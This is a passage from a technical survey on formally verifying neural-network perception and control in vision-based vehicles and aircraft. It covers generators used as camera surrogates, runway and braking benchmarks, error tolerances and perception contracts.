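The times come from different computers, and only the first two include checking a network. They still show how much computation realism requires. The road camera needed 960,000 tiles, and at 10 minutes per tile, bounding the images alone would take 18 years on a single machine.

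How loose the bounds are depends heavily on how far the camera moves, so more realistic scenes don't always have looser bounds. Li and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that computes interval images for scenes made of coloured triangles. On a city scene with a camera movement of ±0.01, both methods had an average gap of 0.11, but the new one took 105 seconds instead of 26 minutes. At ±0.03, the new method's gap was 0.32 and the older method's was 0.14. The older method can't handle a turning camera.

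A splat scene can reproduce textures, shadows and soft edges that nobody would write down as equations, but only as they were at the time of the photographs. A shadow stays in the same place at every hour unless an engineer varies the blobs' colours.

Even under the same lighting, the rendered image may differ from what a camera would record, especially at positions far from where the original photographs were taken. *PRIMU* (2025) calls this difference the rendering error and estimates where in an image it will be large. The bounds from abstract rendering contain every image that the renderer can produce from the given camera positions, but they don't account for rendering error, so a real photograph from one of those positions may lie outside them.

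*QuantileGS* (2026) proposes statistical limits, called conformal bounds, on this error for each colour. An engineer could widen the pixel ranges by these limits, much as Yang and Rinard widened their LiDAR boxes. The guarantee would be weaker than the one for LiDAR, because conformal bounds normally hold for a chosen share of cases that resemble the calibration data. The failures could therefore all occur at a few camera positions.

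## Observation processes learned from images

Nobody has equations for how a real runway looks, with its worn paint, skid marks and changing light. Simulators can draw such a scene, but their rendering software is usually too complicated for a verifier to analyse. An engineer can instead collect images with known states, from a camera or a simulator, and train a neural network to produce the image for each state. Researchers call this network a generator, or a surrogate when it replaces the camera during verification.

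### Joining the generator to the network

One position on a runway can give many different images, so a generator G usually takes latents z as well as the state s. If Z is the range of latents that the specification covers, the observation process is

g(s) = { G(s, z) : z ∈ Z }.

The generator's output is an image, which is what the perception network f needs as its input. Connecting the two gives a single function from the state and latents to the network's output:

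h(s, z) = f(G(s, z)).

For a network that measures one quantity, correctness then means

|h(s, z) − λ(s)| ≤ Δ for every s ∈ S and z ∈ Z.

As with Santa Cruz and Shoukry's hand-built camera network, an ordinary verifier can now work with ranges of s and z, without a separate bounding box for each tile's images.

A counterexample is a particular state and latent from which the generator can produce the exact image. The image therefore always belongs to the specification, unlike some images that Tiler's solver finds.

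A learned generator can also draw the scene incorrectly. Suppose it always puts a lane line 20 centimetres too far to the left. A perfect vision network will seem to be 20 centimetres off, and one that places the line 20 centimetres too far to the right will seem perfect. If the engineer trains the generator and the vision network on the same wrong labels, their errors can cancel, and the proof will not reveal either.

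### Lane markings

In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano and colleagues used a generator to check a perception network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They took 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, cropped them, turned them black and white and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. They trained both the generator and the perception network on these images. The generator's only inputs were the distance and the yaw.

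Their verification covered distances from 0.37 to 3 metres on one side of the marker and yaw angles from about −2 to 10 degrees, with a tolerance of 25 centimetres. Of the 400 cells in this region, their solver proved 218 correct (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%) and could not decide the other 126 (32%). This took 208 hours, even though the images have only 256 pixels and the networks have layers of just 64 units.

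The counterexamples lay close to the marker at negative yaw angles and about 3 metres away at positive ones. An engineer could collect more training images from those positions without looking at the failures.

Real lane markings also have gaps. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a diagonal gap of varying width to about half of the training images and used a latent to represent it. During training, an encoder network computed this latent, a single number, from each image and its state, and the generator learned to reconstruct the image from the state and the latent. The encoder had to be small, because otherwise changing the latent also changed the camera's apparent position.

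With a new perception network, a tolerance of 50 centimetres and a smaller range of distances, the solver proved 89 of 242 cells correct (37%) and found counterexamples in 88 (36%). These results cover latents from −0.1 to 0.1. The latent has no units, so someone has to generate images across this range and look at them to see how wide a gap the proof allows.

### A taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied the idea to a closed loop, in which the network's output steers an aircraft, the aircraft moves, and its new position produces the next image. A simple rule turns the network's estimates of the centreline distance p and the heading error θ into a steering angle:

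φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

With p in metres and the angles in degrees, an aircraft 4 metres off the centreline and parallel to it steers about 3 degrees back towards the line.

The dataset contains 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-metre stretch of a single runway and reduced to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. The generator takes as inputs p, θ and two latent variables that account for the aircraft's position along the runway.

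They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones and a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator was too complicated for most verifiers, so they trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to reproduce its images.

A simple generator trained directly against the discriminator seemed to produce only views of the gaps between dashes. This is a common failure called mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that pass as real. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in the usual place.

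The latents ranged from −1 to 1 during training. After their first verification runs, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often drew flawed images near the ends of this range, so they cut it to −0.8 to 0.8. This removed 36% of the possible pairs of latents. Such a cut needs justification because removing images from g(s) can only make a proof easier. Their reasons were that the images contained visible flaws and that removing them hardly changed how well the generator matched the training images.

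For each of the 16,384 cells, the verifier then bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every pair of latents. Katz and colleagues used these bounds to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach in the next time step, then repeated the process. Because they were verifying the aircraft's path, they did not need a separate tolerance for the network's estimates.

They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has too little time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

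This analysis assumes that the controller updates the steering once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, tried other rates with a modified version of the method. They verified 90% of the cells at one update a second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. Faster updates normally improve control, so the decline comes from the verification method. The method rounds the reachable region outwards to whole cells after each step, so more steps add more rounding.

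The paper's own method for continuous steering verified 84% of the cells. However, it replaces the network with simple linear approximations, and existing tools could neither confirm nor refute these approximations in about 80% of the cells.

### How much of the training data the generator covers

The taxiing proofs hold for every image the generator can make. They apply to the camera's images only if the generator can make those too, so Katz and colleagues measured recall, the share of training images that the generator can reproduce.

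An exact match between 128 pixel values is very unlikely, so they measured distances instead. For each training image xᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, they used a verifier to search the latents for the closest generated image:

rᵢ = min { ‖G(sᵢ, z) − xᵢ‖ : z ∈ Z }.

The double bars stand for the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The recall at a distance r is the share of training images for which rᵢ is at most r.

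Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The same distance spread evenly over all 128 pixels changes each by about 9% of its range, or 23 grey levels out of 255. Katz and colleagues found that most differences were spread across the image. The generator they used had smaller distances than the one with mode collapse, so the measure detected the missing dashes.

Recall at a distance r would exactly equal the coverage of a specification that also allowed every image within r of a generated one. The taxiing proofs have no such margin, so they do not strictly cover a training image that is close to, but not identical to, a generated one. Katz and colleagues left the combination of the generator with pixel noise to future work.

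### What recall misses

If the training data contains no images of a wet runway, a generator can have perfect recall without ever producing one. Katz and colleagues state that the measure relies on representative training data. Their data came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, and they left other weather conditions and times of day to future work. They also measured recall on the training images, which does not show how well the generator would match new images from the same runway.

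Two images can also be close in pixels and still lead to different outputs. For the training image that Katz and colleagues' chosen generator matched worst, the generated image showed the line at the runway's edge at a slightly different angle. This changes few pixels, but the line's angle is evidence of the aircraft's heading. Katz and colleagues checked that the network made similar errors on samples of real and generated images, and that nine simulated runs followed similar paths with either kind. These checks are reassuring but do not bound the difference for other images.

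Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, found that a large reduction in pixel error can produce only a small improvement in how closely a system's behaviour matches its behaviour with real images. One of their tests used Mountain Car, a standard control task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They replaced a GAN with a generator whose average squared pixel error was 21 times lower. The difference between the car's path with generated images and its path with real images fell only from 3.52% to 3.05% of the state range.

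When the generator was then penalised during training for images that led the controller to a different action than the real images did, the difference in the car's path fell to 0.07%, although the pixel error rose slightly. Low pixel error was therefore not enough to make the controller behave as it did with real images.

### One image per state

Geng and colleagues propose a deterministic world model as the generator. A world model is a network that learns to generate the observations of an environment. Theirs has no latents, so it makes exactly one image for each state. They argue that engineers have to choose wide ranges for latents that have no physical meaning, so verification has to cover many images the camera would never take. In their four simulated tasks, the bounds on the margin by which the system met or missed its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

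With only one image per state, however, the proof covers no variation in lighting, wear or anything else outside the state. This is appropriate for Yang and Rinard's road camera, where the offset and angle determine the image completely. The runway images also depend on where the dashes are. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 when a dash is in view and 0.3 otherwise, and each happens half the time. The single value a that minimises the average squared error,

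½(a − 0.9)² + ½(a − 0.3)²,

is 0.6. A deterministic generator trained this way would tend to draw a grey smear that the camera never records, and the proof would cover neither the dash nor the gap. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large lighting variations and cluttered backgrounds.

The penalty on the controller's actions also makes the observation process depend on the controller under test. When Geng and colleagues gave the penalty a very large weight, the pixel error grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its original value while the actions stayed accurate. They say such a model fits the controller instead of the camera, and they used a much smaller weight in their main experiments. Even with the smaller weight, an engineer who retrains the controller would have to check the generator again and probably retrain it.

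### Latents with physical units

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latents but makes each one a physical quantity. In its colour driving scene, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees overhead. The specification can therefore state which lighting conditions it covers, which isn't possible with a range like −0.1 to 0.1 for a latent that has no physical meaning.

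The driving simulator CARLA provides the sun's height for every training image, so the generator needs neither an encoder nor a discriminator. It receives the state and the sun's height and learns to reproduce the image. Akinwande and colleagues train it only on images and never adjust it to suit the controller.

The state determines a set of intermediate patterns, and the latent changes how strongly each pattern appears. If H is one such pattern, the generator replaces it with

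H′ = (1 + γ(z))H + β(z),

where γ and β are learned linear functions of the latent, each including a constant. They take the same value across the whole pattern, so the sun's height can brighten or fade a feature but not move it. This keeps the obstacle in place as the light changes. It probably also makes moving shadows hard to reproduce, because the generator can only blend patterns whose positions depend on the state.

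Akinwande and colleagues compared their world models with earlier GANs on images they had kept out of their own training data. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

| Scene | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
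| Runway | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Runway | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The runway comparison is the most convincing, since the GAN was trained on the test images and still did worse. The colour comparison favours the world model because it received the true height of the sun for each image, while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The GANs for the braking scenes came from another research group, whose training images are not public, so they may have been trained on scenes that looked different.

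These figures do not measure how many camera images the specification contains. Akinwande and colleagues compared each real image with one generated image, whereas measuring recall requires a search over the latents. An RMSE of 0.118 corresponds to about 30 grey levels. The colour world model has only one latent to adjust, so it almost certainly cannot reproduce most of the real images exactly.

### The braking benchmark

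*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) introduced the braking scenes as a test for verifiers. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and a network estimates the distance between them from a 32 by 32 pixel image. A controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to decide how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The car must stop before it reaches the other vehicle. The state space covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

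When Cai and colleagues rounded the reachable region to whole cells after every step, they could not prove a single cell safe, even for a car nearly 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at 0.3 metres per second. At that speed the car moves only 1.5 centimetres in one step, but that takes part of the region into the next cell, and the method then treats the whole cell as reachable. The car can therefore appear to advance 60 centimetres in every step until it hits the obstacle.

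To reduce the rounding, they joined several steps into one larger network and rounded only at the end. Joining two steps let them prove 384 cells safe, and joining three raised this to 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, undecided.

Akinwande and colleagues used the same GAN as Cai and colleagues and resolved all 10,000 cells of the greyscale version, either proving each cell safe or finding a collision that starts in it. They divided difficult cells into smaller pieces and worked backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it. If, at some intermediate moment, a car starting in the cell could not be in any of those states, the cell was safe. Working backwards settled 3,774 cells, more than half of those they proved safe.

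| Images and generator | Verifier | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | 2024 | 2,669 (26.7%) | 3,463 (34.6%) | 3,868 (38.7%) |
| Grey, GAN | 2026 | 6,536 (65.4%) | 3,464 (34.6%) | 0 |
| Colour, world model | 2026 | 4,677 (46.8%) | 3,498 (35.0%) | 1,825 (18.3%) |

A single collision is enough to mark a whole cell unsafe, so an unsafe cell may also contain safe states. The network's errors don't cause most of the unsafe cells. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second each second, so from a speed of v metres per second it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop, which is 25 metres from 20 metres per second and 57 metres from 30. By this formula, a collision is unavoidable in about 32% of the state space, whatever the network estimates.

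The specification for the greyscale result comes close to allowing only one image per distance. The GAN has four latents, which Cai and colleagues drew from a standard normal distribution in training but limited to between −0.01 and 0.01 for verification. The chance of a random draw falling in that range is about 0.8% for one latent and about 4 in a billion for all four.

Akinwande and colleagues used their world model for the colour version, and the proof covers every height of the sun. It even allows the sun to jump from the horizon to overhead between one image and the next, which cannot happen in reality. They resolved 81.8% of the cells, but proved fewer than half of all cells safe. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, so the verified share may still rise. The greyscale run took 1,043 GPU-hours, and the colour run had used 550. They do not claim that their bounds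 account for every rounding error in the software.

They say the colour version had no earlier verification results, which is true at 20 braking decisions a second. At 10 a second, Cai and colleagues had already proved 5,707 cells safe and found 3,517 unsafe, leaving 7.8% undecided. That system also used a different generator and perception network, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

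Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original perception network with a simpler convolutional one. The original used attention, a mechanism for relating distant parts of an image. In a test limited to 10 hours of computing time, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The convolutional network is easier to verify but, for now, less accurate, with an average distance error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the attention network.

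### Proofs about generated images

A network verified by all of these proofs can still fail on a photograph, because the proofs cover only images that a generator can make. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Serrano and colleagues call their result correctness "modulo the learned decoder", meaning relative to their generator, and say that generators add an empirical element to the analysis. Katz and colleagues offer recall as a way to judge how much the guarantee is worth. Cai and colleagues concede that safety with a generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but say it allows analysis beyond simulations and tests. A simulated drive checks one sequence of images, while a verified braking cell covers every starting distance and speed in it and every sequence of latents within the chosen range.

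Akinwande and colleagues say that a guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the generator is faithful, and that their generator has no formal connection to a camera. Their training images came from a simulator, as did those in the other studies. Even a generator that perfectly copied X-Plane's runway would reproduce every difference between that runway and a real one, and comparing its images with more simulator images cannot reveal those differences.

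A failure that the verifier finds is easier to check against the real world than a proof of safety. If the verifier finds that a car 20 metres from an obstacle brakes too late when the sun is low, an engineer can photograph an obstacle from 20 metres in that light and see whether the network misjudges the distance. Akinwande and colleagues cite earlier research in which failures found in world models also occurred in real systems. Photographs can't confirm in the same way that a cell is safe, because the next photograph might be one that the generator can't produce.

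## Choosing the error measure and the tolerance

The state space and the observation process determine which images a proof covers, while the distance d and the tolerance Δ determine which answers count as correct for those images. If an engineer chooses d or Δ badly, a valid proof can still allow mistakes that cause a crash, or a network can fail verification because of harmless mistakes.

### Weighing mistakes by their consequences

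The absolute difference that Yang and Rinard use for measurements has physical units, so an engineer can compare it with a lane width or a stopping distance. But it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A network that overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 2 metres makes the car brake too late, whereas an underestimate of the same size only makes it stop early.

A specification can set a separate tolerance for each direction. Tiler already computes both errors before taking the larger, so this requires no extra work.

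For classes, Yang and Rinard count every wrong answer as an error of 1. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, argue that some mistakes matter more than others. A self-driving car may safely mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They therefore define a distance d(i, j) between the true class i and each possible answer j. The network gives each answer a probability P(j | x), and the specification limits the expected distance:

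Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ ε.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. They took the distances between classes from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Any two animals or any two vehicles are at most 0.22 apart, while an animal and a vehicle are at least 0.26 apart. A limit of 0.23 therefore allows the network to confuse one animal with another, or one vehicle with another, but not an animal with a vehicle.

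This limit applies to an average distance, so a network can pass even when its most likely answer is wrong. For example, the distance between a cat and a truck is 0.28. If a network is shown a cat and gives "truck" a probability of 60% and "cat" 40%, the expected distance is 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168, which is within the limit. The network would fail only if the probability of "truck" exceeded 82%. The distance between a car and a truck is zero, so confusing those two never counts as an error. For a system that acts on the most likely answer, it would be safer to limit the distance between that answer and the correct one.

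Even so, the measure revealed a difference that ordinary testing did not. Qin and colleagues compared two networks with similar accuracy and proved that one met the limit around 93.5% of test images and the other around 84.3%.

They also considered a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up, as accounting software might. Only the error in the total matters here, and for two digits they required the expected error to be at most 1. Suppose both digits are 1s, and the network gives each a 10% chance of being a 7. The total then has an 81% chance of being right, an 18% chance of being off by 6 and a 1% chance of being off by 12. The expected error is 1.2, so the network fails. If it confused the 1s with 2s instead, the expected error would be 0.2 and it would pass. A measure that counted only whether the total was right would score both networks the same.

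Measures like this can be harder to verify. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, the share of cases with neither a proof nor a counterexample rose from 4.2% for two digits to 26.1% for four. (For two digits, the main experiment gives a smaller figure, under 1.5%.)

Both experiments covered only small changes to test images, because Qin and colleagues found it difficult to define all the reasonable inputs. But the measures would work equally well in a specification based on world states, because they compare an output with a true answer however the inputs are chosen.

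### Reading the road-camera bound

At about 5 centimetres per unit, each lane of the road is 2.5 metres wide, so a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane has 35 centimetres to spare on each side. If the network's error reached Tiler's largest offset bound, about 63 centimetres, a car that the network placed in the middle of the lane could be over a line. If the error stayed within about 13 centimetres, the limit that holds in 99% of the state space, the car would still be inside its lane.

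However, the 99% figure measures a share of the state space, not of driving time. It weights every combination of offset and angle equally, though a car spends more time in some than in others. A strip of viewing angles 1.2 degrees wide, across all offsets, makes up 1% of the space. If the large errors all fell between −0.6 and 0.6 degrees, a car driving straight ahead would encounter them constantly. An engineer therefore has to look at where the large bounds are, which Yang and Rinard show in maps of the state space.

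Percentages of the measurement range can also mislead. The bound of 12.66 units is 15.8% of the 80-unit range. If S covered twice that range and the worst error stayed the same, the figure would fall to 7.9%, although the car would be no safer.

### Worst cases, averages and probabilities

The requirement e(x) ≤ Δ limits the worst error, whereas an average can hide rare but serious errors. If a braking system's distance estimate is off by 10 centimetres in 99.9% of images and by 3 metres in the rest, the average error is only 10.3 centimetres. But at 20 images a second, an error of 3 metres occurs about once every 50 seconds.

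A probabilistic tolerance would allow the error to exceed 10 centimetres in at most 0.1% of images. This is more informative than the average error, but it doesn't limit the size of the rare errors or prevent them from occurring in consecutive images. A car might cope with one bad estimate, which the next image corrects a twentieth of a second later, but not with 40 in a row.

The strength of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on what is random. For the noisy LiDAR, Yang and Rinard's guarantee holds with high probability in each state, and only the sensor noise is random. A guarantee for randomly chosen states is weaker, because the network could fail every time in a rarely chosen state.

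### Tolerances that vary with the state

A single tolerance for the whole state space has to be strict enough for the most dangerous state. An error of 2 metres matters much more when an obstacle is 5 metres away than when it is 50 metres away. The tolerance can instead be a function of the state:

d(f(x), λ(s)) ≤ Δ(s) for every s ∈ S and every x ∈ g(s).

Tiler could check this by comparing each tile's error bound with the smallest value of Δ(s) in the tile.

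The engineer should choose Δ before looking at the network's errors. Yang and Rinard describe their network as correct within 12.66 units, but 12.66 is the bound they had just computed for it. Any network passes a test whose tolerance comes from its own results. For example, a network that always returns an offset of 0 would pass with a tolerance of 40 units. The tolerances in the adaptive tiling run also came from earlier results for the same network, so the 99.7% that Tiler verified is good evidence about the tiling method, but not about whether the network is accurate enough for a car.

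### Deriving a tolerance from a steering law

Whether an error is acceptable depends on what the rest of the system does with it. The taxiing aircraft that Katz and colleagues studied steers according to

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is its distance from the centreline and θ is its heading error. If the network's estimates are off by a and b, the controller computes

−0.74(p + a) − 0.44(θ + b).

This differs from the intended steering angle by |0.74a + 0.44b|. If a and b can each be positive or negative, the largest possible difference is 0.74|a| + 0.44|b|.

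The position is in metres and both angles are in degrees. (If the steering angle were in radians, an aircraft one metre off the centreline would steer by 42 degrees, and one ten metres off would have to turn its wheel more than a full circle.) The 0.74 therefore means degrees of steering per metre, and the 0.44 means degrees of steering per degree of heading. Errors of 1 metre and 1.6 degrees can change the steering angle by

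0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 1.6 = 1.44 degrees.

To find out whether this is acceptable, we also need to know how the aircraft moves. It travels at 5 metres per second, and its front and back wheels are 5 metres apart. With one steering update a second, Katz and colleagues describe each step as

p ← p + 5 sin θ,  θ ← θ + tan φ,

with the angles in radians here. Suppose the errors a and b never change. The aircraft then settles on a straight path where the computed steering angle is zero. Its distance from the centreline on that path is a + (0.44 / 0.74)b, which is 1.95 metres for errors of 1 metre and 1.6 degrees.

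Errors that change from one second to the next could push the aircraft slightly further. For small angles, a steering error of one degree in a single step displaces the aircraft in each later step, and the sizes of these displacements add up to 1.38 metres. If the steering error never exceeds 1.44 degrees, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points along it therefore stays within 1.38 × 1.44 = 1.99 metres of the centreline.

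If the aircraft has to stay within 2 metres, tolerances of 1 metre and 1.6 degrees are strict enough. Tolerances of 0.5 metres and 2.4 degrees would also work, because the largest steering error they allow is slightly smaller. An engineer can pick whichever pair is easier for the network to meet.

Separate tolerances can still reject harmless errors. If the network overestimates the position by 1 metre and underestimates the heading by 1.68 degrees, the two errors almost exactly cancel in the steering law. The heading error exceeds its tolerance of 1.6 degrees, but the aircraft steers correctly. Measuring the steering error directly avoids this:

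d = |0.74(p̂ − p) + 0.44(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ 1.44 degrees,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. This works like the error in the sum of digits, because it measures only the part of the mistake that affects the result.

### Perception contracts

For more complicated systems, researchers use a perception contract. This is a function M that assigns to each state s a set M(s) of estimates that the perception software may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

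- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the estimate from the actual perception software lies in M(s).
- **Correctness:** the whole system meets its safety requirement even if the perception software may return any estimate in M(s).

In one kind of contract, the tolerance varies with the state, and M(s) contains every estimate within Δ(s) of the truth. A contract can also centre M(s) on a value other than the truth. If a network's estimate is always about 20 centimetres too high in some position, M(s) can be a small set around that estimate instead of a set around the true value large enough to include it.

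Enlarging M(s) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. If both conditions hold, and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the actual system is safe.

Li and colleagues looked for such a contract for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of regions that shrink towards the runway. The strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary.

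One algorithm builds a contract from sampled images and computes all the positions an aircraft could reach under it. If any of these positions are outside the allowed regions, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, removes some lighting conditions and builds a new contract. It therefore adjusts both the conditions the specification covers and the size of the allowed errors.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract that kept every computed position inside the allowed regions. It removed some lighting conditions with nearly normal ambient light, in which glare from the sun hid the runway points. Some darker conditions remained because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions were unsafe. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm instead found a region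 from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

They also tested a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light. After 23 rounds of removing conditions, the algorithm found a contract that satisfied the correctness condition. All 20 simulated flights under the remaining conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe.

The correctness half of these contracts rests on a calculation of every reachable position, but the conformance half is only an estimate. For the landing system, Li and colleagues aimed for 90% of estimates to fall inside the contract. To be 99.9% confident that the true share was no more than one percentage point below the measured one, they needed

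ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples.

They used 40,000 samples and measured 92.4%. For the drone, they aimed for only 70% and measured 72.4%. The formula assumes the contract was fixed before sampling, but they fitted the contract to the same samples, so the real confidence may be lower.

The safety proof also requires all the estimates to conform to the contract, not just 90%. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% conformed, so about 14 estimates per landing did not. One landing left the region it was calculated to stay within, although it still met the safety requirement. No landing failed, but 30 landings are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

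### Inverse contracts

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known state, but a running system has an estimate and doesn't know the state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a neural network to take an estimate and return a region that should contain the true value. The training penalises regions that miss the true value. It also penalises large regions, because otherwise the network could avoid the first penalty by always returning the whole room.

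They used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad. The perception software was a conventional program that locates a printed marker, not a neural network, and most of its error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracks the quadcopter. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a region at the pad 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high.

The tolerance follows from the size of this box. The quadcopter lands if the region around the estimated pad position fits in the box. Otherwise it moves closer and measures again. As long as the region contains the true position, the motors stop in the right place. The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials with this rule, but failed in 9 of 10 when it acted on every estimate.

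The true position fell outside the regions in 0.19% of measurements under the conditions of the training data. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's delay by enlarging its image buffer, the share rose to 11.05%. A contract learned from data can therefore become unreliable after a small change to the equipment.

Miao and colleagues also use a learned inverse contract in their correction for simulated cars. The correction made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe. All 45 were safe with perfect perception, and the corrected cars took only 2.8% longer on average to finish the course than cars with perfect perception.

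The results differed greatly between the three steering controllers, each of which faced 15 of the 45 scenarios:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point ahead | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, which uses heading and distance from the lane centre | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified geometric controller | 15 | 15 |

All three cars used the same perception software and the same correction, so no single figure for perception accuracy could have predicted which of them would be safe. Miao and colleagues prove that the correction preserves safety if the learned regions always contain the true state. On test data, the regions contained it 91.2% of the time.

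### Controllers that allow for error

An engineer can also design the controller to keep a margin for perception errors. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) starts from a barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The controller may let h decrease, but only slowly when h is close to zero.

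Suppose a cart drives towards a wall, and h is its distance from the wall in metres. One suitable rule limits its speed in metres per second to h. At 5 metres the cart may drive at up to 5 metres per second, and it slows down continuously as it approaches, so it never hits the wall. If the distance estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the cart might be only 4.5 metres away when the estimate is 5. The measurement-robust rule subtracts the possible error from the estimate and limits the speed to 4.5 metres per second.

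In general, the margin grows with the possible error, and it can also grow with the strength of the control action, because a strong action based on a wrong estimate can do more harm. If the error is too large, no action may satisfy the rule. Dean and colleagues derive a tolerance for each state that guarantees that a suitable action exists:

Δ(s) = max { A(s) / 2K₁, B(s) / 2K₂ }.

A(s) measures how strongly the controller can change h in state s, and B(s) measures how much room the system has if the controller does nothing. K₁ and K₂ limit how quickly these quantities can change from one state to the next. The error must stay below the tolerance Δ(s), which is large where the controller has a strong influence or the system is in little danger. A perception system needs the most training data where the tolerance is smallest.

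The method was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A learned model, which was not a neural network, was trained on 800 camera images to estimate the vehicle's position and tilt. An ordinary barrier controller left the safe region, although its largest estimation error was 0.183. The measurement-robust controller, which allowed for errors of up to 0.2, stayed inside. Its largest error was 0.201, so this run supports the method but doesn't strictly meet the conditions of the proof.

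Dean and colleagues also assume that each image determines the state uniquely. This rules out cases like the road that looks the same at every size.

### Which error bounds are proved

All these methods prove something about safety, but most of them rely on an error bound that nobody has proved.

| Work | Source of the error bound | What follows if the bound always holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Rinard, road camera | Proved for the modelled camera | The estimates are accurate, but there is no vehicle to keep safe |
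| Li and colleagues, landing | Estimated, with 92.4% of samples inside | The aircraft stays in the allowed regions |
| Sun and colleagues, quadcopter | Learned, with 0.19% of measurements outside | The motors stop inside the box |
| Miao and colleagues, car | Learned, with 91.2% of test data inside | The car stays in its lane and avoids the car ahead |
| Dean and colleagues, Segway | Assumed to be 0.2, with errors of up to 0.201 in simulation | The Segway stays in the safe region |

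Tiler could in principle supply the missing proof of conformance. Its tiles already give a separate error bound for each part of the state space, and an engineer could use these bounds as a contract and check whether the controller is safe with them. The contract would hold for every image in the specification instead of for most of a sample. However, Li and colleagues say the perception software in their two systems is far too large for current verification tools, so they treat it as a black box that they can only sample.

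### Verifying the whole loop without a tolerance

Katz and colleagues avoided choosing a tolerance by verifying the aircraft's path directly, and the braking studies did the same for a car. This approach can prove the safety of systems that a contract would reject, because it uses the errors the network makes in each state. A contract has to allow for any error in M(s) at every step, including sequences of errors the network could never produce.

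For example, suppose a network overestimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline by 20% on both sides. At 8 metres its error is 1.6 metres, which exceeds the 1-metre tolerance we derived from the steering law. But the error always makes the aircraft steer back more strongly, which may be harmless. Direct verification would take this into account, while a tolerance of 1.6 metres would also have to allow for errors that steer the aircraft outwards.

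Direct verification also works for networks that turn images straight into actions without estimating a position. The output of such a network has no true value to compare it with, so λ and Δ have no obvious meaning.

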